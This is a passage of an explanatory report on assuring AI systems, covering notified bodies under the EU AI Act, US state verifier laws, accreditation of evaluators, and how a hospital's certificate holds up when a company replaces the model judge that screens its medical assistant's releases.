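| The authority suspends or restricts it | Either the authority confirms within one month that the affected certificates pose no risk and sets a timeline for putting things right, or it confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime and states whether it can still look after existing ones | No fixed limit |
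| The authority withdraws its approval | The authority in the company's country confirms that the systems pose no risk, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility in writing and completes its assessment within 12 months | Nine months, which the authority can extend by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total |

If a suspended body can't look after its existing certificates, the company has three months to confirm in writing that another body has temporarily taken over. Certificates that the suspended body should never have issued are not protected, and the authority must require the body to suspend or withdraw them.

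Under the Act, a body that plans to close must also warn its clients at least a year ahead. One that loses its approval, wholly or partly, must tell them within 10 days. The authority then has three months to report on how the loss affects certificates, and must ensure that the body's files are kept and that other authorities can get them on request.

Suppose a notified body loses its approval on 1 March 2029. It must tell the company by 11 March. If a second body takes responsibility and the authority sees no risk, the certificate lasts until 1 December. The second body has until 1 March 2030 to finish its assessment, so if it needs all that time the company will also need a three-month extension. (The wording leaves some doubt about whether the 12-month maximum includes the first nine months, but the deadline for the assessment suggests that it does.)

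For most of a year, then, the certificate could depend on a body that had accepted responsibility in writing but had not finished examining the system. This is a sensible compromise, because otherwise every affected system would have to come off the market on the day its assessor failed. Article 36 allows it only as a grace period and requires the new body to repeat the assessment, whereas MD 2 lets the new certifier continue from the previous certifier's audit.

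Article 36 covers changes in a notified body's status. It has no procedure for a company that chooses to switch assessors, or for an assessor that changes its clinicians, prompts or model judge.

The EU AI Act's rules for the bodies that assess high-risk AI systems have applied since 2 August 2025, well before most companies will need those bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems after delays to technical standards and national assessment arrangements. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

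The transition may itself cause some assessors to be replaced. Under the regulation, bodies already approved under product-safety laws can assess high-risk AI systems in those products, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That power ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. If a company has its system assessed early, its assessor could be unable to continue unless the assessor obtains approval under the AI Act in time.

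### Independent verifiers in the United States

Several US states are building a version of this ladder for AI, with the state in place of the accreditation body. The state approves independent verification organisations, which are private, expert-led bodies that assess AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws as they stood in October 2026.

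| State and bill | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods; verifiers need the designation by 2028, but developers need not use one |
| California, AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Pilot with up to five approved verifiers |
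| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have annual independent audits from 2028; the law names no body to approve auditors |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission studies whether the model would work |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence, which the state can revoke if a verifier loses its independence or its methods become obsolete |

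In Connecticut's pilot, the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers to assess AI systems against standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil case, but can still be sued. If the state removed a verifier from the pilot, a judge might have to decide how much weight to give its earlier approvals. The comparison by Kalkar and colleagues includes Ohio's grounds for revoking a licence, but no equivalent of Article 36 for companies whose verifier has closed or lost its status.

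Health care has a private scheme that is closer to the hospital's situation. The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025) sets out how the Coalition for Health AI certifies organisations that validate medical AI. A provider must disclose conflicts of interest and hold a SOC 2 Type II report, which is an outside audit of its security controls over a period of time. The coalition may accept a provider with the less demanding Type I report if it is working towards Type II. Providers that offer validation reports must use the coalition's tests for the relevant use, such as predicting sepsis.

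That last requirement does the most to make providers interchangeable, because a hospital can compare figures from two providers that run the same tests. But publication is optional, and the coalition does not receive the confidential results unless the customer agrees in writing, so a hospital might never learn that an earlier provider had reported worse figures. A provider that breaks the conflict-of-interest rules gets a warning, then three months off the list, then removal with a chance to reapply after a year. The procedure includes no step for reviewing the reports the provider has already issued.

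### Who chooses and pays

In most of these arrangements, the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* presents this as the main flaw in the plans for independent verifiers, since a strict verifier risks losing clients to a lenient one.

Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Replacing an evaluator in this way works better the more firmly buyers believe that all accredited evaluators are equal. MD 2 offers some protection, because the new certifier must ask why the company is leaving its previous certifier and read the old audit reports, but the new certifier also has an interest in winning the client.

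Supporters of accreditation reply that accreditors police the certifiers. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always look biased, and that this is why accreditors are needed. Certifiers pay their accreditors too, but often can't choose between several. Britain, for instance, has only one, UKAS.

Another proposal, from Kalkar and colleagues, would change how verifiers are paid. Companies would pay fees into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would choose each verifier and pay it for completing stages of the work, regardless of the result. A company could object to a verifier only because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat assessments, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block. This would stop companies from shopping for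 favourable verdicts, but it would need legislation and several institutions that don't exist yet.

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a strong reason to want accurate assessments, because they would lose money if they misjudged a risk. They would still need competent assessors, and an insurer that changed its assessor would face the same problem as the hospital.

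### Two certifiers, one set of evidence

Accredited certifiers might also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in AI, but the conditions for it exist. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the proposal for a compulsory fund, told Fathom that in every engagement she has to help clients define what "good" means. Brown says numbers are hard to compare across firms when each invents its own tests.

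Suppose the company keeps judge A but changes its audit firm. The old firm's clinicians found 500 bad answers in 10,000, and judge A's verdicts matched theirs 97.6% of the time. The new firm's clinicians are stricter about missing warnings and count another 200 answers as bad, none of which judge A had flagged. Judge A's agreement rate falls to 95.6%, below the 97% bar, and it loses its certificate although neither the judge nor the answers have changed. A more lenient firm could certify a judge that the old firm would have failed, and the company would have no reason to complain.

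The usual remedy in laboratory work is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares the results. Kalkar and colleagues want proficiency testing for people who evaluate AI, under ISO/IEC 17043, the existing standard for such schemes. Every accredited firm would mark the same few hundred medical answers, and an accreditor could refuse to treat two firms as interchangeable if one regularly found 40% more bad answers than the other.

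### Competence is not accuracy

A competent, impartial and consistent firm can still use a method that fails to measure what the hospital cares about. Any accredited firm that applied the March criterion correctly would have passed judge B.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore separate the competence of evaluators from the validity of their methods. They borrow a remedy from forensic science, where "scientific foundation reviews" examine what evidence shows that a technique works, and under what conditions. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make a related complaint that AI governance in general checks how companies build systems and neglects how the systems turn out. They compare it with buying a car, where good manufacturing practice is reassuring but buyers also depend on tests of the finished car and reports of accidents on the road.

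This objection often applies to accreditation in practice, but accreditors can check verdicts as well as procedures. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body re-examine a mix of randomly chosen assessments, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints, much as the US regulator of financial auditors does. If a conclusion lacked support, the verifier would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. They also propose slipping test cases into evaluators' ordinary work where possible, so that evaluators couldn't take special care over them.

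The test would need many cases. If a firm's clinicians overlook 10% of dangerous answers, they have a 12% chance of catching every dangerous answer in a test that contains 20, and about a 4% chance in a test that contains 30. Most AI evaluators don't face a test of either size. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying them currently exist.

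### Who certifies the certifier?

Each level of accreditation depends on the one above it, and the top level has nothing above it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this old worry.

Mahran describes any evaluator by the cases it can't tell apart. Suppose an audit firm reads the assistant's answers but not the conversations before them. Two patients ask whether they can take ibuprofen, and the assistant tells both that they can, with food. One of them had mentioned earlier that she takes a blood thinner, which makes the advice dangerous. The firm sees two identical cases, so it must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. More care or training can't fix this while the firm reads only the answers.

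An accreditor who inspects the firm's files will find nothing wrong, because the files contain only the answers. To find the problem, the accreditor has to see something the firm does not. Someone must then confirm that the accreditor sees enough, and that person would need to see still more. Mahran notes that this chain need not be endless, because a finite set of cases can be divided only so finely. But nobody lower down can confirm that the person at the top has reached the finest division. If two cases look identical to the firm and a supervisor treats them differently, the firm learns that the supervisor can distinguish them, but not that the supervisor is right about either.

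One reply is to compare verdicts with the facts, and Mahran's own theorems give this considerable support. If an evaluator can't distinguish two cases that have no correct verdict in common, it must fail a test that includes both. The person running the test needs only a reliable answer key, not better judgement than the evaluator. A clerk could therefore catch the firm if a proficiency test included the two ibuprofen conversations and the key gave the right verdicts. Guessing would not help the firm for long. For a closely related test, Mahran proves that an evaluator that answers at random passes such a pair at most a quarter of the time, and that the chance shrinks fourfold with each repetition.

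The theory also gives a reason to hide test cases among ordinary ones. If the firm can't tell them apart, it can't be careful with the test cases and lenient with the rest.

Passing a test with an answer key shows only that a firm can handle the cases in the test, so it can't show that the firm would notice a danger nobody thought to include. Mahran's deeper objection is that whoever writes the key has blind spots too. How much this matters depends on where the answers come from. For a coding assistant, a program can run the proposed fix and check whether the tests pass, so people need to worry only about whether they chose good tests. For a maximum dose, the key can come from the medicine's official product information, which is based on trials and years of patient reports. These sources can be wrong, but software crashes and patients' illnesses expose their mistakes, so finding them doesn't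 require a wiser accreditor.

It is harder to test firms on whether an answer was cautious enough, because the key has to come from clinicians. An accreditor who based the key on one of the two clinicians in Afrasyab's study would fail firms that an accreditor using the other would pass. Accreditation bodies currently evaluate each other, but this helps only where one of them notices something the rest have missed. On questions like caution, replacing the accreditor could change the results as much as replacing the judge did.

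## Certifying the whole chain and reassessing it after a change

The hospital's protection depends on the judge, the 5% rule and the assistant working together, so a well-tested judge and a competent audit firm would not be enough on their own. Supporters of whole-chain assurance therefore want the claim to cover one exact configuration, meaning a particular model with its prompts, tools, evaluators and setting. When any part changes, the claim lapses until someone checks whether it still holds.

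The hospital would then get a certificate that covers what it cares about, the rate of bad answers. The certificate might guarantee that the company will release no version of the assistant with more than 3.4% bad answers, as long as the company uses judge A with a named prompt and parser and applies the 5% rule, and the questions are in English and come from adult patients. Once the company installed judge B, the hospital would know that the 3.4% limit was no longer guaranteed.

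### The case for one exact configuration

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two clinical tools built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The tools behave differently even though the model's weights are identical, so testing the model alone cannot show which is safer. They express this as B = f(M, S, C), where behaviour depends on the model, the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools and interface) and the context of use.

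One experiment suggests that certifying the model and the scaffolding separately and then combining the results would fail. It gave three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) four different system prompts and 15 medical, legal and technical requests, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders, who did not know which prompt had been used, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. An instruction to state uncertainties and assumptions and to suggest checks raised Claude's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, but GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four prompts. A company that certified the instruction on Claude and then switched to GPT-4o would therefore lose its effect.

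Each of those averages comes from only 12 transcripts, and no real users took part. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about model judges. But a judge's marking prompt is an instruction too, and there is no obvious reason to expect judge B to respond to it as judge A did.

Existing tests would probably not reveal such a loss. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders rate 16 benchmarks on eight properties that matter once people use a system, such as whether it asks about missing information. None of the 16 measured whether answers help users check them, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works. The eight properties come mostly from research on how people interact with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a different list would expose different gaps.

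Components can also cause harm together when none has obviously failed. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress, and each party has seen only the part of the process it runs.

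### Eleven questions for each join

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) explains how two sound results can fail to support a conclusion that seems to follow from both. In one example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. These results don't show that a law firm's reviewed memos are reliable, because nobody tested the tool's search. If the search misses a controlling case in one request out of five, lawyers looking for invented citations may not notice the omission, and up to a fifth of the memos could be defective even though both figures are correct.

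According to Reynolds, two results can be combined only if they match on the object tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Even then, the combination can be wrong. If better systems make mistakes that reviewers find harder to spot, an average catch rate will overstate how well review works for the best systems. Li, for example, found that judges accept more failed fixes from more capable coding agents.

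Reynolds turns these requirements into eleven questions. The table applies shortened versions of them to the join between the audit firm's March check and the company's next release decision.

| Question | Answer when judge B marks the next release |
|---|---|
| Is it the same object? | No. The clinicians checked judge A. |
| Are the cases alike? | Not quite. The March answers came from an earlier release. |
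| Does the earlier result supply the quantity that the next step uses? | No. The check produced an agreement rate, and the 5% rule uses the share flagged. |
| Are the conditions the same? | Only if the company kept the prompt and settings, and the parser can read judge B's replies. |
| Do the periods match? | No. The check covers March and the decision comes later. |
| Are the assumptions compatible? | No. The 5% rule gives a fixed level of safety only if the judge's error rates stay the same. |
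| Is the evidence independent? | Unknown. Judge B and the assistant may share an underlying model. |
| Does the uncertainty carry forward? | No. The firm checked a sample, but the company treats the judge's accuracy as settled. |
| Does the new claim need the earlier result at all? | Not if clinicians label a sample of the new release. |
| What finding would defeat the claim? | Nobody named one. A sample showing clearly more than 3.4% bad answers would do. |
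| Does the conclusion stop where the evidence stops? | No. The firm checked the judge's verdicts, and the hospital relies on the assistant's answers. |

Some of these answers would be just as bad if the company had kept judge A, so an auditor who asked these questions in March would have found the weak connection before the replacement caused any harm.

### What reopens when the judge changes

Reynolds uses an invented law firm to illustrate a claim that applies only to one configuration. The firm freezes the model, database index, search settings, prompt, drafting template, citation checker and review instructions, and accepts the tool for a type of request only if it can show that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective. For requests about termination clauses, one memo in 200 is defective and the upper confidence limit is 2.35%, so the claim is supported. For requests about notice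 periods, 18 in 200 are defective, so the claim is defeated. Both findings still hold for the frozen configuration after a component is replaced, but the claim is "unresolved" for any later model or database because nobody has tested one.

Reynolds argues that an update reopens only the claims whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes, so the firm may not have to start again. To identify those claims, an assessor needs a dependency map, which lists each claim or record with everything it depends on. This is the hospital's map when judge B replaces judge A.

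| Claim or record | Depends on | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition (what counts as a bad answer) | Marking rules | Survives |
| Labelled cases | Clinicians, marking rules, the release that wrote the answers | Survive |
| Access records (what the auditor saw, and when) | The auditor's and the company's logs | Survive |
| Judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate | Judge, prompt, parser, labelled cases | Reopen; 90% and 2% become 70% and 1% |
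| Flagged rate | Judge, prompt, parser, current release | Reopens; 6.4% becomes 4.45% |
| Release decision | Flagged rate, flag limit, judge's error rates | Reopens; the limit must fall from 5% to 3.35% |
| Auditor's sampling result | Judge, labelled cases, audit criterion | Reopens; about 97.6% agreement becomes 97.55% |

The company has to work through the reopened claims in order, starting with the error rates, then the flag limit, and finally the release, which fails as it did under judge A. If it redid only the auditor's sampling result, judge B would pass, and the company might wrongly conclude that everything was fine.

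None of this requires clinicians to read more answers, as long as the labelled cases come from the release under review. If they come from the previous release, the judge's error rates may not apply, for the reasons that Ameur and colleagues and Li found. Clinicians would then need to label a fresh sample, which would take 200 hours for 4,000 answers. Reassessing an updated assistant therefore takes far more clinician time than reassessing a new judge.

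If the clinicians change instead, the flagged rate remains valid because they had no part in producing it. The labelled cases need to be reassessed, along with the judge's error rates, the release decision and the auditor's sampling result, which all depend on them.

The map is reliable only if its middle column is complete, because a company that forgot to list the parser would not know to recheck anything after changing it. Reynolds thinks that software could fill in and compare most of the entries, but that deciding which differences could overturn a claim takes expertise. Records of the configuration are often missing as well, and without them nobody can tell whether it has changed. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the publisher had left out at least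 one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

### What should trigger a reassessment

The simplest trigger for reassessment is a date. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Large frontier developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls.

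A developer cannot put off an annual audit by arguing that nothing important has changed. But if it replaces a model judge the week after the audit, no outsider has to look at the new judge for almost a year. Between audits, the Act does require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

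Article 43 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, and it also includes any change of intended purpose. Systems that keep learning in use get an exception for changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered. The rule covers changes to the system, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply to replacing a judge that only tests the assistant from outside.

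Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how an event trigger can miss effects further along a chain. In his invented hospital, one AI system scores the risk of surgery and feeds its scores to two others, one that advises on anaesthetic doses and one that raises the alarm when a patient gets worse. A fourth system uses the alarm system's output to allocate beds. The risk system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared the update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. Yet the anaesthetic and alarm systems may now receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. A dependency map would reopen the claims for both systems, and then the claim for bed allocation.

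The remaining option is to reassess when behaviour changes by more than a set amount, whatever the cause. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has described two ways to measure how much a modified general-purpose model differs from the original. One compares the models' capabilities or their answers to the same questions, and the other uses indirect measures of the modification process. The results could help regulators decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

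When the judge is a model, the company would do better to track its error rates on labelled cases than the share of answers it flags. A judge that caught 80% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 2.5% of good ones would flag 6.4% of the release, the same as judge A, but miss twice as many bad answers. A trigger based on the flagged rate would not go off. Reynolds reports a similar effect in data from *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the typical comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average.

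The next table shows how each trigger responds to four changes that might happen in April, a month after the annual audit. The event list contains "new judge" and "new release". The measured trigger goes off if a judge's catch rate on the saved labelled answers falls by more than five points.

| Change in April | Annual audit | Listed event | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B replaces judge A | Reassessed in 11 months | Reassessed at once | Reassessed after the next test run |
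| A judge just as good replaces judge A | Reassessed in 11 months | Reassessed at once, needlessly | No reassessment |
| A new release words its mistakes more smoothly | Reassessed in 11 months | Reassessed at once | No reassessment, because the saved answers are old |
| Patients start asking about a new medicine | Reassessed in 11 months | No reassessment | No reassessment |

No single trigger does well in every row, which is a good reason to combine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining triggers by matching each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Releases and serious incidents would prompt a review, and software would continuously monitor configuration and the behaviour of the model's interface.

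They pair this with "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the developer deploys the model, together with criteria for a material change. After such a change the certificate would lose its full status until a review. They point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. For the hospital, the unwritten condition that the evaluators stay the same would be written down, and the certificate would lose its full status if they changed. The certificate could still keep that status after an unannounced change that does not trigger a review, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should require recertification.

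### How often auditors examine the whole chain

Aviation regulators have long required audits of how an aircraft's parts work together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for equivalent audits in AI. They searched six academic databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 documents. To qualify, a document had to concern an audit of an AI system and examine interactions beyond the model itself. At least two reviewers screened each document, and 58 qualified.

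Of those 58, 65.5% proposed or outlined a way of auditing rather than applying an existing method. At most two documents (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. More than half did not specify an auditor, and nearly three quarters relied on internal auditing, often because outsiders could not get access to the data or the model. Providers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them rarely worked together to trace the whole supply chain. In the hospital's case, the same gap would leave out the judge's provider, which has the best information about changes to the judge.

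The review probably understates current practice. Its search ended before ISO and IEC published their 2025 standard for certifiers of AI management systems, and academic databases include few of the audits that firms carry out privately. But these gaps seem unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Whole-chain assurance has mostly been designed rather than put into practice, so there is little evidence about what it costs or how often it catches a bad replacement.

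### The cost of reassessment

If the company released a new version of the assistant every month and clinicians labelled 4,000 answers each time, the labelling would take them 2,400 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. With 1,200 answers a month, it would take 720 hours a year, and they could estimate a 5% share of bad answers to within about 1.2 points. That is precise enough to detect a release with 8% bad answers, but not to tell 5% from 4%.

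Reynolds makes two replies to the objection about cost. The first is that much of the earlier work can be reused, which the hospital's map supports for a new judge but not for a new release. The second is that a broad approval is expensive because it covers many claims. A firm with less money can study a modest number of past cases, run the tool alongside normal work without acting on its output, and log incidents, provided it accepts a narrower approval. The hospital could also start with a narrower approval, letting the assistant answer questions about storing medicines before allowing questions about doses.

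This answers the objection only in part. Companies update assistants often, and each update requires reassessing the claims that need the most human labour. A small supplier might respond by releasing fewer updates, which would leave some mistakes unfixed.

### Calling a change minor

If reassessment is expensive, the company has a reason to decide that a change doesn't require it. Both laws leave the company some discretion. In Illinois, the developer's own framework describes when a modification is substantial enough to disclose. In the EU, Schnurr points out, providers can choose strategically how broadly to scope the first assessment, because changes it anticipated may not require a new one. If a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside its product with a newer one, whether the product needs reassessment may depend on what the vendor wrote years earlier. As of June 2026, the Commission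 was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

A numerical threshold leaves less to argue about, but a company can get around it through a series of small changes. Suppose the tolerance is a five-point fall in the catch rate, and successive judges catch 90%, 86%, 82% and 78% of bad answers. Each judge is within tolerance of the one before, but the catch rate has fallen 12 points in total. If the company must instead compare each new judge with the 90% judge that the auditor examined in March, the judge at 82% triggers a reassessment.

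The auditor should also fix the threshold before seeing any results, and someone other than the company should run the test. Reynolds warns that an evaluator can make a failing claim pass by narrowing it, and that declaring the claim in advance reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about changes before they happen, and caution auditors against overreacting. A company that lost its certificate every time it reported a small change would soon stop reporting them.

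### Cover while the reassessment runs

Under a strict reading, the certificate would lapse on the day judge B arrives, leaving the hospital without an assured assistant for a month or more. Four clinicians labelling half-time would need about three weeks to read 4,000 answers, and the auditor would need more time after that.

The map shows that the gap affects only the next release, which has to wait. The judge decides which releases go out and has no part in answering patients, so the evidence for the release the hospital already uses, which passed under judge A, is still valid after the judge is replaced. If the judge screened each answer before a patient saw it, or if the assistant itself had changed, that evidence would no longer describe what patients were getting.

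A grace period is harder to justify here than when an assessor closes. Under Article 36 of the AI Act, a certificate can remain valid after the body that issued it closes because the system has not changed. After a change in the chain, the old certificate may be wrong. It is safer to keep the assessed configuration in place until the new one has passed, except for urgent fixes that clinicians check by hand. For a planned upgrade, the company can do this by running both judges side by side. If the provider is retiring judge A, the company can do so only while judge A is still available.

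## Keeping the evaluator fixed or preserving its evidence

If the company never replaced judge A, it would not need to reset the flag limit or pay clinicians to label answers for a new judge. Supporters of the fourth position therefore want the assurance to apply to one evaluator, which would stay in service for as long as anyone relied on its verdicts. Where that is impossible, they want the company to preserve enough evidence for someone to examine the verdicts later.

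### The case for avoiding substitution

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that a stable identity lets a regulator check, at any later date, whether the system in use is the one that passed. If it is, the certificate stands, and if not, the system needs a new one. Without this check, the regulator must either repeat every audit on a schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system. The hospital could check the judge in the same way and act on the result without understanding error rates.

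A fixed judge also makes releases easier to compare. If judge A flags 4% of one release and 6% of the next, a change of judge cannot explain the difference, so the company can look for the cause in the assistant, the questions or chance.

The drawback is that evidence tied to one model expires with that model, as Facchini points out, so its value depends heavily on how long the company can keep judge A.

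### Pinning a version

The simplest method is to "pin" the judge by requesting a dated version, such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, instead of a general name that the provider can move to a newer model. The company's records then show which version it requested, but it has to trust the provider to have used that version. Pinning works only until the provider retires the version. On Anthropic's own platforms, requests to a retired model fail.

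Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, use Siddiqui's census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months (range 3.9 to 40.3), and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years.

The census omits some retirements. It also leaves out models that are still running, so it may understate how long a typical model lasts. Its entries for two Gemini 2.5 models use a planned date that Google later changed, and a model's release date may differ from the day it became available on a particular platform. Still, Anthropic recently retired Claude Opus 4.1 after a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months, both sooner than the median.

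A model's retirement date can also depend on where the company buys access. Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 5 as active until at least 30 June 2027, but *Scheduled for Retirement*, a page from the German reseller T-Systems, gave 30 November 2026 as its last day. Databricks, a data platform that also offers other companies' models, sometimes redirects requests for a retired model to a similar version for a while to give customers time to move. This keeps their software running, but a customer that had pinned a particular model as its judge would be getting verdicts from a different one.

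The rest of an evaluator can change even when its model is pinned. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. A company that ran its judge at a fixed temperature must stay on an older interface or change the judge. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and hosted evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, well before it retires many of the models customers used with them.

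### Running an open-weight judge

Some developers publish their models' weights, so a company can download them and run the judge on its own machines for as long as it likes. It can also record a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file, and use it later to check that the file hasn't changed. The digest doesn't cover the prompt, the settings or the parser, so the company has to record those separately.

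Paying a cloud company to run the weights gives up most of this advantage. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* typically covers only the two or three latest stable versions of a model, with 14 days' notice before one is removed.

Rerunning an old judge also requires a compatible computing environment. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a way to audit companies that fine-tune models (train them further) on a customer's behalf. An outsider can inspect the decisions and recompute the summaries from its saved records, but repeating the audits would also require the model's weights, matching versions of the model and data, and a compatible graphics processor and software.

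Even an unchanged model may not give the same verdict twice. Ku and Siddiqui report on two families of open-weight models that made approve-or-decline decisions, with each model run three times per case at temperature zero. In each family, the decision varied in 2 of 100 combinations of model and case. Keeping a judge fixed therefore keeps its error rates stable at best, and rerunning it on a single disputed answer could give a different verdict.

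### Leaving the weights with a third party

A company can't download a proprietary judge model, but the provider could place a copy in escrow. An independent custodian would hold the weights and run or release them under agreed conditions, such as a lawsuit. Escrow would prove that a particular file still exists and allow new tests after the provider retired the model, but it would not prove that the provider had used that file to serve the company on a given day. The provider could also deposit a useless file, so the custodian would have to compare the copy with the live model on the day it arrived.

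For now, the closest thing to escrow is a provider's promise to keep its own weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objects that this makes the models' preservation depend on the company's survival, and suggests arranging for others to take over if it fails.

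Stored weights don't help an auditor who can't run them. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available as an exception. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access, but the company does not commit to doing the same for every other model.

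### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a signed record, produced by a computer's processor, of which program ran. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs a system around it for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agency records a digest of the original application, strips out hidden text and metadata, and records a digest of the cleaned version.
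2. The processor loads the evaluator into a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. It computes a digest of the software, weights, marking rules and prompt, and signs it.
3. An outside verifier compares this digest with a published list of approved ones.
4. The model scores the application, and the protected program signs the score together with the digests and the time.

Anyone who holds the signed record can check that the approved model, rules and prompt produced the score, and that nobody altered it afterwards. The applicants never see the rules. In the hospital's chain, if a company quietly installed judge B, the resulting digest would not be on the approved list.

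Attestation establishes an evaluator's identity but not its accuracy. Bicakci notes that a badly trained model or flawed marking rules would pass every check as long as the agency used them consistently. Judge B would still miss 150 bad answers if it were on the approved list. An agency that decides which versions are approved has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer that a regulator, a standards body or a group of several interested parties keep the list.

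When the weights are secret, a matching digest means even less to outsiders. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that a verifier learns that "something with this digest is running" and nothing about how it behaves. Imamura proposes running the audit inside the protected area too, so that the processor signs a record linking the digest of the weights to the test result. The hospital could then connect the judge in use to a measured catch rate without seeing the weights. Imamura's prototype so far runs a security scanner on a Python script, which is a much smaller job than testing a language model.

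A signed audit has other gaps. A developer could run twenty audits and show customers only the best, so Imamura recommends that customers specify the test. The signatures also depend on the hardware, and researchers have used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from current processors. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party to host the machines. When a chip maker withdraws trust from a flawed version of its platform, records signed under it stop being valid until someone reruns the audit, which is impossible if the judge is no longer available.

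### Three questions about an old verdict

Companies may have to answer for an evaluator's verdicts long after it has been retired. *Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists the technical documentation, the quality-management records, any changes a notified body approved, any decisions it issued, and the declaration of conformity. Article 19 requires providers to keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months. As Ku and Siddiqui point out, neither article requires a model to remain callable.

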